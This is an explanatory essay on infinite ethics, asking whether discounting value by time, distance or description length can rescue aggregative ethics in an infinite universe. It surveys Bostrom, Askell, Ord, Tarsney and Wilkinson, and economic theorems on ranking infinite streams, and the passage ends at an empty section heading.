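# Should ethics discount value across space and time in a vast or infinite universe?

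## Why does adding up value fail in an infinite world, and what would discounting change?

Infinite ethics is the part of moral philosophy that deals with worlds that contain infinitely many people or go on forever. These worlds are a problem for any theory that takes the goodness of a world to be roughly the sum of the good and bad things in it. In an infinite world, that sum is often infinite or does not exist, and nobody seems able to change it. One proposed solution is discounting, which gives a benefit less weight the further away it is, usually in time but possibly also in space, so that distant parts of the world add less and less to the total. Economists routinely discount future benefits, mostly for reasons unrelated to infinity, but philosophers have been much more suspicious of the practice.

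### What to add up over

To add up value, we have to choose what to sum over. Philosophers call whatever carries value a location, which could be a person, a moment of experience, or a region of spacetime. In a finite world, the total is the same whichever we choose. In *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics*, the philosopher Amanda Askell (2018) describes five people, born on the same day, who each enjoy 10 units of wellbeing a year for 50 years and then die painlessly. Adding year by year gives 50 units a year for 50 years, or 2,500 units. Adding person by person gives 500 units for each of the five people, which is also 2,500.

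In an infinite world, adding up value by generation and adding it up by person can favor different policies. Askell imagines an endless series of generations and a choice between two policies, A and B, that would bring exactly the same people into existence. Under A, each generation has three people with 1 unit of value each, for a total of 3. Under B, each generation has only one person, with 2 units. Every generation is better off under A, but every person is better off under B. This conflict would not arise with a finite number of people, because A would run out of people sooner than B, whereas with infinitely many people neither policy runs out. Nine people, for example, would fill three generations under A, for a total of 9 units, and nine generations under B, for a total of 18.

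The ordinary way of adding up value rests on two assumptions. In *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023) call them additivity (the value of a world is a weighted sum of the values at its locations) and impartiality (every location gets the same weight, wherever and whenever it is). Discounting keeps additivity but gives up impartiality.

### How an infinite total leads to paralysis

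The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the problem in *Infinite Ethics* (2011). He calls a world canonically infinite if, for some fixed amount, however small, infinitely many locations have at least that much positive value and infinitely many have at least that much negative value. The fixed minimum matters because infinitely many goods can have a finite sum if they shrink fast enough. For example, 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on adds up to 1. But if infinitely many goods all reach some minimum size, their sum is infinite, and the same goes for the bads.

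Preventing a famine in such a world adds a large but finite amount of good. Infinity plus a finite amount is the same infinity, so the total good does not change, and neither does the total bad. Subtracting the bad from the good does not help, since infinity minus infinity has no definite value. In a world with infinitely many locations at +1 and infinitely many at −1, for example, the running total stays near zero if we count one good location for each bad one, but grows without limit if we count two good locations for each bad one. The good locations never run out, and the values alone do not determine which order to count in. Bostrom calls the result infinitarian paralysis, in which no act makes the world better or worse, and causing a famine counts as morally equivalent to ending world hunger.

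Utilitarians are not the only people with this problem. Bostrom argues that it also affects theories that average wellbeing across people, theories that give extra weight to the worst off, and mixed theories on which promoting wellbeing is one duty among several. (The other duties would survive, but this one would have nothing left to recommend.)

Cosmologists take an infinite universe seriously partly because space looks flat or very nearly flat. If space does not wrap round and rejoin itself, as is usually assumed, flat space is infinite, and so is "open" space, which has negative curvature. *DESI DR2 Results IV* (2026) combines distance measurements from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument, a survey of galaxies and quasars, with observations of the cosmic microwave background. It puts the curvature parameter at 0.0021 ± 0.0011, where zero means flat and a positive number means open.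 Curvature alone cannot settle whether space is infinite, because a flat space that wraps round may be finite, as Copi, Mihaylov and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Topology of the Universe*. Searches for signs of wrapping have found nothing definite, but they exclude only some of the possible shapes. Another reason is inflation, the theory that the early universe went through a burst of rapid expansion. *A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse* (Janssen, 2026) explains that in the "eternal" form of inflation, the multiverse can become arbitrarily large and old.

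Askell argues that if space is infinite, and every large enough region has some fixed chance of containing people, then we should expect infinitely many people. One can doubt these premises, but that does little to avoid the problem. The expected value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, so even a one-in-a-million chance of infinite value makes the expected value infinite. Bostrom, like Tarsney and Wilkinson, concludes that the mere possibility of an infinite world is enough to make the calculation fail. Even somebody who thinks the universe is probably finite faces the same tie between all available acts.

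### What a discount weight does

The effect of discounting is easiest to see in a world with no negative values. Bostrom's simplest example is an immortal person who enjoys either 1 unit of wellbeing a day for ever or 2 units a day for ever. Nearly anyone would choose 2 units, yet both streams sum to infinity. Ord (2025) observes in *Evaluating the Infinite* that the standard theory of summation has only one positive infinite value, so all infinitely good things tie.

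Now multiply the value at each step by a discount weight that falls by 1 per cent a step: 1 at step 0, 0.99 at step 1, 0.9801 at step 2, and in general 0.99^t at step t. Call the weighted total of the 1s S. Everything after step 0 is the whole stream over again, starting one step later and so at 0.99 of the weight, which means that

S = 1 + 0.99 × S, and therefore S = 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100.

The stream of 2s has a weighted total of 200. One extra unit at step 2 adds about 0.98 to either total, so once again, helping somebody makes the world better. Weighting also works for streams that vary. If no step is worth more than some fixed amount M, the weighted total cannot exceed 100 × M.

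Most of the finite total comes from the early steps. Half of the 100 comes from the first 69, and the infinitely many steps after the 459th add less than 1 unit between them. An extra unit at step 1,000 adds about 0.00004 to the total, though it might be just as large a benefit to just as deserving a person.

### Discounting for other reasons

Pure discounting gives a benefit less weight only because of when or where it occurs. Much of the discounting in economics is of other kinds, which do not remove the infinity.

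The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*, sets out the usual framework. For each time, add up the wellbeing of everyone alive; multiply the result by a discount factor for that time; then sum over all times. A factor that falls with time, applied to wellbeing itself, expresses pure time preference. But economists also discount consumption, meaning the goods and services that people use, and there they can have a different reason. The two come together in the Ramsey equation, which organises much of the debate:

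r = δ + ηg

Here r is the discount rate on consumption, δ is the rate of pure time preference, g is the growth rate of consumption per head, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Suppose δ is zero, η is 1 and growth is 2 per cent a year. Consumption is then discounted at 2 per cent a year, although a unit of wellbeing in a century's time counts as much as one today. People in that century will be about seven times as rich, so an extra pound will do about a seventh as much for them. Tarsney (2017), in *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change?*, makes the same distinction between ethical arguments for pure time preference and economic arguments that treat time as a stand-in for growth, and argues that neither makes a discount rate a good guide to climate policy. Growing wealth has no bearing on infinite totals of wellbeing, because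 it changes how much wellbeing a pound buys without changing how much that wellbeing counts.

Uncertainty is more easily confused with pure discounting, because the numbers can be identical. If each step brings a 1 per cent chance of extinction, the chance that anyone is alive at step t is 0.99^t, and the expected total of the stream of 1s is 100, just as before. But a chance of extinction lowers the expected value of a future benefit because the benefit may never arrive. It gives no reason to care less about somebody who does live at step 1,000. It also yields a finite total only if the stream is certain to end sooner or later. If there is even a one-in-a-million chance that the stream lasts for ever, the expected total is infinite again. The risk of human extinction also doesn't make the total finite if infinitely many people live in other galaxies.

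### Conditions on a ranking of worlds

Arguments about infinite worlds depend on a few conditions that a ranking of worlds might satisfy, and on what to conclude when a ranking can't compare two worlds. In the examples, each number is the wellbeing at one location.

- Pareto principle: if some locations are better off and none is worse off, the world is better. So 1, 2, 1, 1, 1, … is better than 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, ….
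- Finite anonymity: swapping the wellbeing of finitely many locations leaves a world equally good. So 5, 7, 1, 1, 1, … is exactly as good as 7, 5, 1, 1, 1, ….
- Unrestricted anonymity: any rearrangement of wellbeing among locations, even infinitely many of them, leaves a world equally good. So 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, … is exactly as good as 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, …, since each consists of infinitely many 1s and infinitely many 0s.
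- Completeness: for any two worlds, one is better or they are equally good. So there has to be some verdict on 1, 0, 1, 0, … against 0, 1, 0, 1, ….
- Incomparability: neither of two worlds is at least as good as the other. Somebody who can find no verdict on 1, 0, 1, 0, … against 0, 1, 0, 1, … may conclude that they are incomparable.

Incomparability differs from equality. If two worlds are equally good, any improvement to one makes it better than the other, but two incomparable worlds may remain incomparable after a small improvement. One can also apply the Pareto principle either to persons or to positions in spacetime, and this choice can change which option is better. Of Askell's two policies, B is better when the principle is applied to persons, and A is better when it is applied to generations.

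For a fixed, finite set of locations, simple addition satisfies Pareto, both forms of anonymity and completeness. In infinite worlds, these conditions can't all hold. The pair used above, which Askell takes from Luc Van Liedekerke, shows that unrestricted anonymity conflicts with Pareto. Since 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, … is a rearrangement of 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …, unrestricted anonymity ranks the two equally, but Pareto ranks the first higher because one location has gained and none has lost. Most writers respond by keeping Pareto and requiring only finite anonymity.

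If values stay within fixed bounds, a discounted total satisfies Pareto, because every weight is above zero, and completeness, because any two ordinary numbers can be compared. But it breaks even finite anonymity. With weights of 0.99 per step, 7, 5, 1, 1, 1, … beats 5, 7, 1, 1, 1, … by about 0.02, only because the larger benefit comes first. Likewise, 1, 0, 1, 0, … scores about 50.25 and 0, 1, 0, 1, … about 49.75, so discounting ranks two streams that might otherwise have gone unranked, but only because the first starts with the 1.

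### Sufficient, necessary, desirable

Wei Dai's *Problems in AI Alignment that philosophers could potentially contribute to* (2019) includes this in a list of philosophical questions that arise in designing AI: "What kinds of (e.g. spatial-temporal) discounting is necessary and/or desirable?" Whether discounting is necessary, whether it is desirable, and whether it is sufficient are separate questions.

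Discounting would be sufficient only if it prevented paralysis in every world we might inhabit. It works for an immortal whose wellbeing stays constant over time. Discounting by time alone would fail in a universe with infinitely many people alive at once, and Bostrom objects that discounting by both time and distance also fails if value grows faster than the discount weights shrink.

Discounting is necessary only if no other method can compare infinite amounts of value. Comparing the immortal's two streams day by day favours the stream of 2s without any weights, and several writers have built more general methods for comparing infinite worlds without discounting. Ord, one of these writers, calls pure time preference a controversial and premature workaround.

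Ord finds discounting undesirable because it changes how people rank options even when everything is finite. For example, with the weights used here, 1 unit now beats 2 units at step 100, which together count for about 0.73. Those who think that distance in time or space matters in itself may find this acceptable. Others could grant that only discounting would give them a complete ranking of infinite worlds and still reject it, preferring to accept that some worlds can't be compared.

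## Would discounting by time and distance make the total finite?

Discounting by time alone fails if infinitely many people are alive at once, because they all get the same weight, so even the first minute has an infinite total. Discounting by distance alone fails if even one planet stays inhabited forever, because the planet's weight never falls, and its total is infinite however small that weight is. Bostrom concludes that the weights would have to fall with both time and distance, although the philosopher Derek Parfit thought nobody would defend discounting by distance.

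### How fast the weights must fall

Distance is harder to discount than time because there is more space at greater distances. A sphere of radius r has a surface area of 4πr², so a thin shell 200 light-years away has four times the volume of an equally thin shell 100 light-years away. For the total to be finite, the weight given to value in each shell has to shrink faster than the shells grow.

Exponential weights do this easily. Let the weight at distance r be e^(−kr), where k is the discount rate per light-year, and suppose that every cubic light-year contains one unit of value. Multiplying the area of each shell by its weight and adding up all the shells gives the total at one moment:

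∫ 4πr² e^(−kr) dr = 8π/k³, with r running from zero to infinity.

If k is 0.01, or about 1 per cent per light-year, infinite space counts as much as 25 million cubic light-years at full weight. Only about 8 per cent of that total comes from within 100 light-years of us, because the volume of each successive shell grows faster than the weights fall until r reaches 200. If we also discount time at 1 per cent a year, an endless future adds up to a finite total, 100 times the figure for one year.

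Weights that fall as a power of distance make the total finite only if they fall faster than 1/r³. Under an inverse-square rule, every shell of the same thickness counts equally, and there are infinitely many shells. Under an inverse-cube rule, the total grows by the same amount each time the distance doubles, so it still has no limit.

In negatively curved space, discounting by a power of distance is never fast enough, because the area of a sphere of radius r eventually grows in proportion to e^(2r/R), where R is the radius of curvature. An exponential discount is fast enough only if its rate k exceeds 2/R. In practice this threshold is very low. If the curvature is 0.0021, the central value from the DESI survey, R is roughly 300 billion light-years, and any rate above about 0.6 per cent per billion light-years is enough.

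### When value grows with distance

These results assume that value has the same density everywhere, and Bostrom objects that it might not. If we number the regions of space outwards from us, region n could have weight 2^(−n) but contain 2^n units of value. Each region would then add 1 to the total, making it infinite. Steeper weights would make the total finite in this world, but for any weights above zero, we can describe a world in which each region's value is 1 divided by its weight, so the total is again infinite.

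In such worlds, the discounted total would be the same infinity even if every region contained a million times as much value. Discounting would therefore rank the two worlds equally, so it would also violate the Pareto principle. The only sure remedy Bostrom finds is to give zero weight to everything beyond some finite distance. This would create what he calls an "ethics-free zone", where people would not count at all, however much they suffered. Even this would fail if a single location within the boundary could have infinite value.

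A defender of discounting can reply that physics rules these worlds out. A brain needs some minimum volume and time to experience a given amount of pleasure, and Wilkinson, in *Aggregation in an infinite, relativistic universe*, infers that a finite region can hold only finite value. But every region in Bostrom's example already has finite value, and discounting needs a single cap that applies to all regions of the same size. Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin, in *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology*, argue that the number of possible histories is finite, which would supply such a cap. If only finitely many histories are possible in a region of a given size over a given time, one of them has the highest value, and no region of that size can exceed it over that time. Sandberg and Manheim (2021) argue more broadly that the value our decisions can create has an upper limit, unless current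 physics is wrong in fairly fundamental ways.

How reassuring this is depends on that "unless". A commenter on *the upper limit of value*, an online discussion of Sandberg and Manheim's paper, puts the chance that we are wrong about the finitude of physics above 0.1 per cent. And even if we were certain that some cap exists, we might not know what it is. Suppose there is a 1/2 chance that each cubic light-year contains 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance that it contains 4, a 1/8 chance that it contains 8, and so on. With the weights used above, each of these worlds has a finite total at any moment. But each of the infinitely many possibilities adds 25 million units to the expected total, so the expected total is infinite.

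This is the St Petersburg gamble in another form. For every positive whole number n, the gamble has a 1 in 2^n chance of paying 2^n. Every payout is finite, but the expected value is infinite. Ord points out that a one-half chance of playing therefore has the same expected value as playing for certain. A discounter could avoid this problem by comparing only the differences that two acts would make in each possible world, since these may be finite. But if they are, the comparison works just as well without discounting.

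A finite total doesn't guarantee that our acts can change it, either. Bostrom considers a rule on which extra wellbeing adds less to a world the more wellbeing it already contains. If U⁺ is the total amount of positive wellbeing and U⁻ the total amount of negative wellbeing, the value of the world is

V = e^(−U⁻) − e^(−U⁺).

V always lies between −1 and 1. But in a canonically infinite world, both terms are zero whether or not we prevent a famine. Weights based on position avoid this failure, because a nearby benefit keeps its weight however much wellbeing there is elsewhere.

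### Whose time and whose distance?

According to special relativity, observers moving at different speeds measure different times and distances between the same two events, so "a year from now" and "100 light-years away" don't have the fixed meanings assumed so far. Marginal Revolution's *The economics of relativity* (2006) describes hypothetical astronauts who travel at nearly the speed of light and return millions of years from now, having hardly aged. If we discount by Earth's clocks, their safe landing is so remote that there is hardly any reason to give them enough fuel for it, even though it might be only a few years away by the clock on board.

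Under relativity, two people who discount by time can also disagree about which of two outcomes is better. Suppose two colonies lie 50 light-years from Earth in opposite directions, and we can send medicine to only one of them. Either delivery would arrive in 100 years by Earth's clocks, so people on Earth give both the same weight. Two travellers pass Earth, and each other, at 60 per cent of the speed of light, one heading for each colony. For each traveller, the delivery to the colony ahead is 87.5 years away and the delivery to the colony behind is 162.5 years away. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, these deliveries get weights of about 0.42 and 0.20. Each traveller therefore favours the colony ahead, although the two are in the same place at the same moment and may know the same facts.

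Wilkinson is mainly concerned with other theories, but notes that pure time discounting has this problem too, and finds it absurd that an outcome could become better because the person judging it speeds up. The objection is strongest against people who discount only by time and assume that everyone shares the same present. People who discount by distance from the agent already accept some disagreement of this kind, because people in different galaxies measure distance from different places.

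One might try to avoid the disagreement by using a quantity that all observers measure alike. Special relativity has one, the spacetime interval s:

s² = Δx² + Δy² + Δz² − Δt²,

with distances in light-years and times in years. But a weight that depends only on the interval can't make the total finite. Consider an event 1,000 years from now and 999.9995 light-years away. Its interval from us is almost exactly the same as that of an event here in one year's time, because a traveller going fast enough to reach it would age only one year on the way. Events at this interval stretch out across space without end, and even a thin layer of spacetime around them has infinite volume. If value has the same density everywhere, every such layer contains infinite value, and multiplying it by any weight above zero leaves it infinite.

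Wilkinson uses a different method of comparing worlds, which avoids infinite volumes by measuring intervals from a point in the agent's past and considering only the agent's possible future. Each region within that future has a finite volume. Exponential weights based on these intervals would give a finite total, but the total would depend on which past point we chose and would grow without limit as that point approached the present. The line from the point to the agent would also single out one state of motion, which using intervals was supposed to avoid.

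A better reply is to measure time and distance in the frame where the cosmic microwave background has the same average temperature in every direction. Earth moves at only about 0.1 per cent of the speed of light relative to that frame. If everyone used it, the two travellers would agree. The blog post *Utilitarianism and Relativity Realism* points out that observations are compatible with a single true frame, although nothing in relativity requires one. One can still ask why morality should depend on a frame that the laws of physics don't single out, and a universe with a less even distribution of matter might not have such a frame. But in a universe like ours, using this frame would make the weights definite enough for the earlier calculations to apply.

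### Counting only what we can affect

A cut-off at some chosen distance looks arbitrary. A more natural boundary is the limit of what we can affect. Bostrom calls this the causal approach. We add up only the changes that an act would cause, rather than all the value in the world. In one of his examples, happy and unhappy people alternate along a line that is infinite in both directions, and you can raise one person's wellbeing by one unit. The line has no definite total, but the change is +1. Unlike a discount, the causal approach gives full weight to everything we can affect.

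Current physics suggests that our reach is finite. The effects of our actions cannot travel faster than light, and the accelerating expansion of the universe may cut us off from all but a finite part of it within a few billion years. Tarsney and Wilkinson add that the universe is heading for heat death, a state in which life as we know it is impossible, so the part of the future we can affect can contain only a finite amount of value.

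The causal approach is awkward for theories on which acts are right because they make the world better. In Bostrom's example, you ought to help the person on the line even though the total value of the world is undefined whether you help or not. Some people will not mind this, but uncertainty about physics is a greater difficulty. Bostrom argues that if there is any chance that an act changes infinitely many locations by at least some fixed amount, the expected value of its effects is undefined. We could stipulate that effects travelling faster than light don't count, but if we came to think such effects quite likely, it would be wrong to ignore the people they helped or harmed. Slower effects might also reach infinitely many people, for example in a spatially infinite universe that goes through endless cycles.

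Tarsney and Wilkinson discuss several other ways in which our reach might be infinite:

- After heat death, random fluctuations might go on producing brains for ever. Tarsney and Wilkinson consider this the closest of their examples to established physics. It may also be the least troublesome, because we can't predict how our acts would affect those brains. The probability of any particular brain appearing is the same whatever we do, so it gives us no reason to choose one act over another.
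- Events in our universe might affect other universes, and our descendants might even create new ones deliberately. By helping humanity survive this century, we would make that more likely.
- Future computers might perform infinitely many operations in a finite time and simulate infinitely many minds.
- On evidential decision theory, which evaluates acts partly by what they are evidence for, our choices could matter beyond our causal reach. If infinitely many people elsewhere face the same choice as we do, our choosing to help is evidence that they will help too.

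Combining the causal approach with discount weights would deal with some of these cases. Brains that appear long after heat death would get tiny weights, and their total discounted value would be finite if value per region has a cap. But the weights would not help with infinitely many minds inside one computer, because all would be at nearly the same distance from us.

### Weighting by length of description

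Another proposal, UDASSA (short for "universal distribution + absolute self-selection assumption"), discounts by how hard it is to specify where someone is, rather than by distance. According to *UDASSA* on Issa Rice's wiki, Wei Dai first proposed it on a mailing list, and Paul Christiano arrived at it independently in 2011. It began as a theory of how likely you are to find yourself having a particular experience, but one can also use its probabilities as moral weights.

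In *UD + ASSA*, Finney (2005) describes the universal distribution as the fraction of all possible computer programs that produce a given pattern as output. A program of n bits accounts for a fraction 1/2^n of the possibilities, so patterns with short programs get most of the weight. Finney expects a moment of somebody's experience to get its weight mainly from programs with two parts, one that generates the universe and one that finds the person within it. People who are harder to find need longer programs and so get less weight.

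To see why the total is finite, imagine an infinite row of people and a code that uses 1 bit to specify the first person, 3 bits for each of the next two, 5 bits for each of the next four, and so on. The first person's weight is 1/2. The next two have 1/8 each, or 1/4 together, and the next four have 1/32 each, or 1/8 together. All the weights add up to 1, so if each person has one unit of wellbeing, the weighted total is one unit.

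In three-dimensional space, the coordinates of a typical place at distance r take about 3 log₂ r bits, which gives a weight of about 1/r³. With weights of exactly 1/r³, the total would just fail to be finite. But a program also needs a few bits to mark where the coordinates end, and these make the weights fall just fast enough for the total to be finite. The coordinates start from whatever is easiest to describe, rather than from the agent, so two travellers who pass each other can agree on the weights.

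They would still have to agree on a universal Turing machine, an idealised general-purpose computer. Finney notes that the distribution depends on this arbitrary choice and cannot be computed exactly. Switching machines changes the weights by at most a constant factor, so the total stays finite, but the factor can be large enough to reverse a comparison between two people. Dai (2007), in *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, regards the proposal as a useful stepping stone but flawed, partly because it rules out anything a computer could not simulate.

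Bostrom's growth objection also applies here. If the first person in the row has 2 units of wellbeing, the next two have 8 each, the next four have 32 each, and so on, then each person contributes 1 after discounting and the total is infinite. One could reply that the weights apply to single moments of experience, and that a moment can contain only so much pleasure or pain. This reply relies on the same physical cap as before, and it is just as uncertain where that cap lies.

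The weights also have odd effects when the total is finite. Moving somebody from fourth place in the row to an empty first place makes their wellbeing count 16 times as much, even if they notice no difference and are the only person in the world. Issa Rice's wiki makes a similar point about two people on Earth. If one takes k fewer bits to locate than the other, that person gets 2^k times the weight, and the weight can change as they walk around.

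One well-placed person's wellbeing can even outweigh infinite suffering. If the first person in the row has 2 units of wellbeing and everyone after them has −1, the total is 1 − 1/2, so the world counts as good. Discounting by time has the same consequence. At 1 per cent a step, 69 steps at +1 slightly outweigh an eternity at −1 afterwards.

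## Can infinite worlds be compared without discounting?

We can compare many infinite worlds without discounting, but any ranking that respects Pareto and finite anonymity will either leave some pairs unranked or be impossible to write down. Economists reached this result in stages, and their early results seemed to prove that we have to discount.

### The theorems that seem to force discounting

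In 1960 the economist Tjalling Koopmans showed that some natural-looking assumptions about endless streams of wellbeing imply impatience, meaning that in at least some cases a stream gets better if a larger benefit swaps places with a smaller one that came before it. He assumed that a single number measures the value of each stream, that this number changes continuously (if wellbeing changes only slightly at every step, so does the number), that wellbeing at the first step makes some difference, and that there are a best and a worst stream. He also assumed separability, which means that we can rank what happens at the first step without looking at the later steps, and rank the later steps without looking at the first. His last assumption was stationarity, which means that if two streams have the same wellbeing at the first step, we can delete that step from both and keep their ranking. With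 a stronger form of separability, the number has to be a discounted total.

If delaying a stream of value by one step multiplies its total value by a fixed factor a, then an endless stream of 1s has the value S = 1 + aS. If delay didn't change the value, a would be 1 and the equation would become S = 1 + S, which no real number satisfies.

In 1965, Peter Diamond showed, without assuming separability or stationarity, that no continuous numerical score satisfies both Pareto and finite anonymity. The conflict is easiest to see with a stronger kind of continuity than his theorem needs. Suppose the 1 in the stream 1, 0, 0, 0, … moves one place to the right, again and again. By finite anonymity, each new stream is exactly as good as the one before. But every position eventually settles at 0, so the streams approach 0, 0, 0, 0, …. If their scores must also approach the score of that stream, then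 1, 0, 0, 0, … is no better than 0, 0, 0, 0, …, which violates Pareto.

Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that, even without continuity, no way of scoring streams with ordinary numbers satisfies both Pareto and finite anonymity. Their proof starts with a list of all the fractions between 0 and 1. Each real number r between 0 and 1 gets a stream with a 1 at position n if the nth fraction is below r, and a 0 there otherwise. Turning one of the stream's 0s into a 1 makes it better, so the scores before and after the change mark off an interval on the number line. Raising r even slightly turns infinitely many 0s into 1s, which gives a better stream than adding the single 1 did. (If the single 1 is at a position where the stream for the larger r still has a 0, finite anonymity lets us move it to one of the positions that changed.) So the intervals for different values of r never overlap,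 and each contains a fraction that no other interval contains. But there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so no such scoring can exist.

But a ranking doesn't have to use scores, and Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that complete rankings satisfying Pareto and finite anonymity exist. William Zame (2007) and Luc Lauwers (2010) later showed that any such proof needs the axiom of choice, which lets mathematicians assume that infinitely many arbitrary choices have been made without giving a rule for making them. Every ranking that satisfies both conditions and can be explicitly described is therefore incomplete, as Jonsson and Voorneveld explain in *The limit of discounted utilitarianism* (2018).

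Discounting therefore appeals mainly to people who want an explicit ranking of every pair of streams, and even they could give up Pareto instead. Everyone else can keep both principles and try to rank as many pairs as they can.

### Adding up the differences

The least controversial method is to subtract one world from the other, location by location, and add up the differences. Tarsney and Wilkinson compare 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, … with 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, …. Both totals are infinite, but subtracting the second world from the first gives −1, +1, +1, 0, 0, …, which adds up to 1, so the first world is better. Anything our choice doesn't affect cancels out. If somebody exists in only one of the worlds, they count as having a value of 0 in the other.

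Tarsney and Wilkinson extend the method to uncertain outcomes. Suppose a fair coin toss determines how well things go at infinitely many distant locations, and our act changes only whether those locations do well on heads or on tails. The act may change what happens at every one of them, but each location's chance of doing well stays the same. We can therefore ignore these locations and compare the expected values at the locations where the chances differ.

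It is hard to reject this method without rejecting addition altogether. Lauwers and Peter Vallentyne, who defend Pareto for infinite worlds in *Infinite Utilitarianism*, showed that a ranking must agree with the method if it satisfies Pareto, matches ordinary addition when totals are finite, and stays the same when we add the same values to both worlds. Wilkinson sets out these conditions in *Infinite aggregation and risk* (2020).

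The method works only if the differences have the same sum in every order. Subtracting the stream 4, 0, 4, 0, … from 3, 2, 3, 2, … gives −1, +2, −1, +2, …. The sum of these differences grows without limit if we add them in the order given, but falls without limit if we add three −1s for each +2. So the method can't rank the two streams, although 4, 0, 4, 0, … averages 2 and 3, 2, 3, 2, … averages 2.5.

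### Counting outwards

If the steps are successive days, the obvious order to use is chronological. The running totals of 3, 2, 3, 2, … are 3, 5, 8, 10, 13, 15, …, and those of 4, 0, 4, 0, … are 4, 4, 8, 8, 12, 12, …. From the fourth day on, 3, 2, 3, 2, … always has the higher total, so it is better. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite time* notes, a world can be better by this test even if it is worse in the short run.

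Expansionism, which Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan developed in 1997, applies the same idea to space and time together. We pick a starting point, add up the value within some distance of it in each world, and let the distance grow. If one world's total eventually becomes larger and stays larger, whatever the starting point, that world is better. In one of their examples, evenly spaced happy lives fill space at a single moment in the first world, and at that moment and every later one in the second. With one dimension of space and one of time, a circle of radius r contains about 2r lives in the first world and about 1.6r² in the second, so the second is better by this test.

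Expansionism can also respond to amounts of wellbeing that adding up differences misses. Meacham, in *Too Much of a Good Thing*, imagines a line of babies, one at each integer. We can give 9 units of wellbeing to each baby at a positive number and nothing to the rest, or 1 unit to every baby. The differences between these options have no definite sum. But a region that grows evenly in both directions includes about as many babies on each side, so expansionism favours the 9s. If we replace the 9s with 1.1s, it favours giving every baby 1 unit. Meacham doubts that this is an advantage, since it assumes that the two halves of the line are equally large, and it is disputed whether people's arrangement should matter.

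### Letting the discount shrink to nothing

Jonsson and Voorneveld start from discounting and ask what happens as the discount rate approaches zero. If the weight falls by a factor δ at each step, the discounted total of 1, 0, 1, 0, … exceeds that of 0, 1, 0, 1, … by

1 − δ + δ² − δ³ + … = 1/(1 + δ).

With a discount factor of δ, the stream 1, 0, 1, 0, … is worth 1/(1 + δ) more than 0, 1, 0, 1, …. This difference approaches 1/2 as δ approaches 1, so the vanishing-discount test ranks 1, 0, 1, 0, … higher by half a unit. Some versions of the running-total test also rank it higher, because its running total is never lower. But if the second stream is 1/4, 1, 0, 1, 0, … instead, the higher running total alternates between the two streams, while the vanishing-discount test still ranks 1, 0, 1, 0, … higher, by 1/4.

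The bias towards early steps disappears as the discount factor δ approaches 1. With a discount of 1 per cent a step, 7, 5, 1, 1, … beats 5, 7, 1, 1, … by about 0.02, but that gap is 2 × (1 − δ), which shrinks to zero. The method therefore satisfies finite anonymity. It also satisfies Pareto, because a gain for one location doesn't shrink to zero.

Delaying an entire stream still makes it worse. If nothing happens at the new first step, the loss is the stream's long-run average, which is 1 unit for a stream of 1s and 1/2 for 1, 0, 1, 0, …. Ord shows that Pareto requires losses of this kind, even though they may look like leftover impatience. Delaying 1, 2, 3, … by one step gives 0, 1, 2, …, which is also the result of taking 1 unit from every location.

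Some pairs remain unranked, as the theorems of Zame and Lauwers suggest. In an example that Jonsson and Voorneveld adapt, gains of 1 at steps 4, 12, 48, … alternate with losses of 1 at steps 6, 24, 120, …. As the discount shrinks, the total keeps swinging between 3/4 and 1, so the method can't rank this sequence against a single gain of 0.9.

### Infinite totals and long-run averages

Basu and Mitra's proof rules out only ordinary numbers. At Ord's suggestion, Bostrom described a way of using the hyperreal numbers, which include infinite ones, and Ord has since developed it further. In this method, the value of a stream is the whole sequence of its running totals. A stream of 1s has the running totals 1, 2, 3, …, an infinite number that Ord calls ω. A stream of 2s is worth 2ω. Adding one unit anywhere in the stream of 1s makes it worth ω + 1, and losing the first unit makes it worth ω − 1.

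One such sequence is larger than another if it is ahead at a "large" set of positions. A set that includes all but finitely many positions counts as large. But if a sequence is ahead only at odd positions, we have to decide whether the odd or the even positions count as large. An ultrafilter is a complete and consistent set of such decisions. There are many possible ultrafilters, and nobody can fully specify one.

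The running totals of 1, 0, 1, 0, … and 0, 1, 0, 1, … differ by 1, 0, 1, 0, …. The first stream is therefore better by 1 if the odd positions count, and the two are equally good if the even positions do. The choice matters much more for 1, −2, 3, −4, …, whose running totals are 1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3, …. Its value is about ω/2 if the odd positions count and about −ω/2 if the even positions do, so an arbitrary choice determines whether the world is infinitely good or infinitely bad.

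To avoid arbitrary verdicts, Ord accepts a verdict only if all ultrafilters agree on it. This gives the same ranking of streams as running totals. Ord also suggests averaging over ultrafilters, though it is unclear how to define the average. If odd and even positions had equal weight, 1, 0, 1, 0, … would beat 0, 1, 0, 1, … by 1/2, as it does with a vanishing discount.

Ord argues that this undermines a common argument for discounting, though running totals already undermine it if we only need to rank streams. Hyperreal numbers also measure how much better one stream is than another, which helps when we have to weigh chances. But they don't yet give a full theory of infinite worlds. To add up value across space, the method needs a central point from which to start counting. It also has trouble distinguishing worlds where infinitely many people are alive at once from worlds with finite value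 at each moment. The stream 1, 3, 5, … has finite value at each moment, and its running totals are 1, 4, 9, …, so it is worth ω². A world with ω units at every moment would seem to be worth ω × ω, which is also ω².

Marcus Pivato has explored long-run averages, which can distinguish a stream of 1s from a stream of 2s without infinite numbers. But the streams 0, 1, 1, 1, … and 1, 1, 1, 1, … have the same average. No finite change can alter the average, so preventing a famine would again make no difference. Discounting has the opposite fault, which *Problems and Solutions in Infinite Ethics* describes as a "dictatorship of the present". If one stream beats another, there is some date after which no change within the usual bounds could reverse the result. Adding a discounted total to a term that responds to infinitely long changes avoids both faults, but the discounted part still violates finite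 anonymity.

### Relativity and the order of counting

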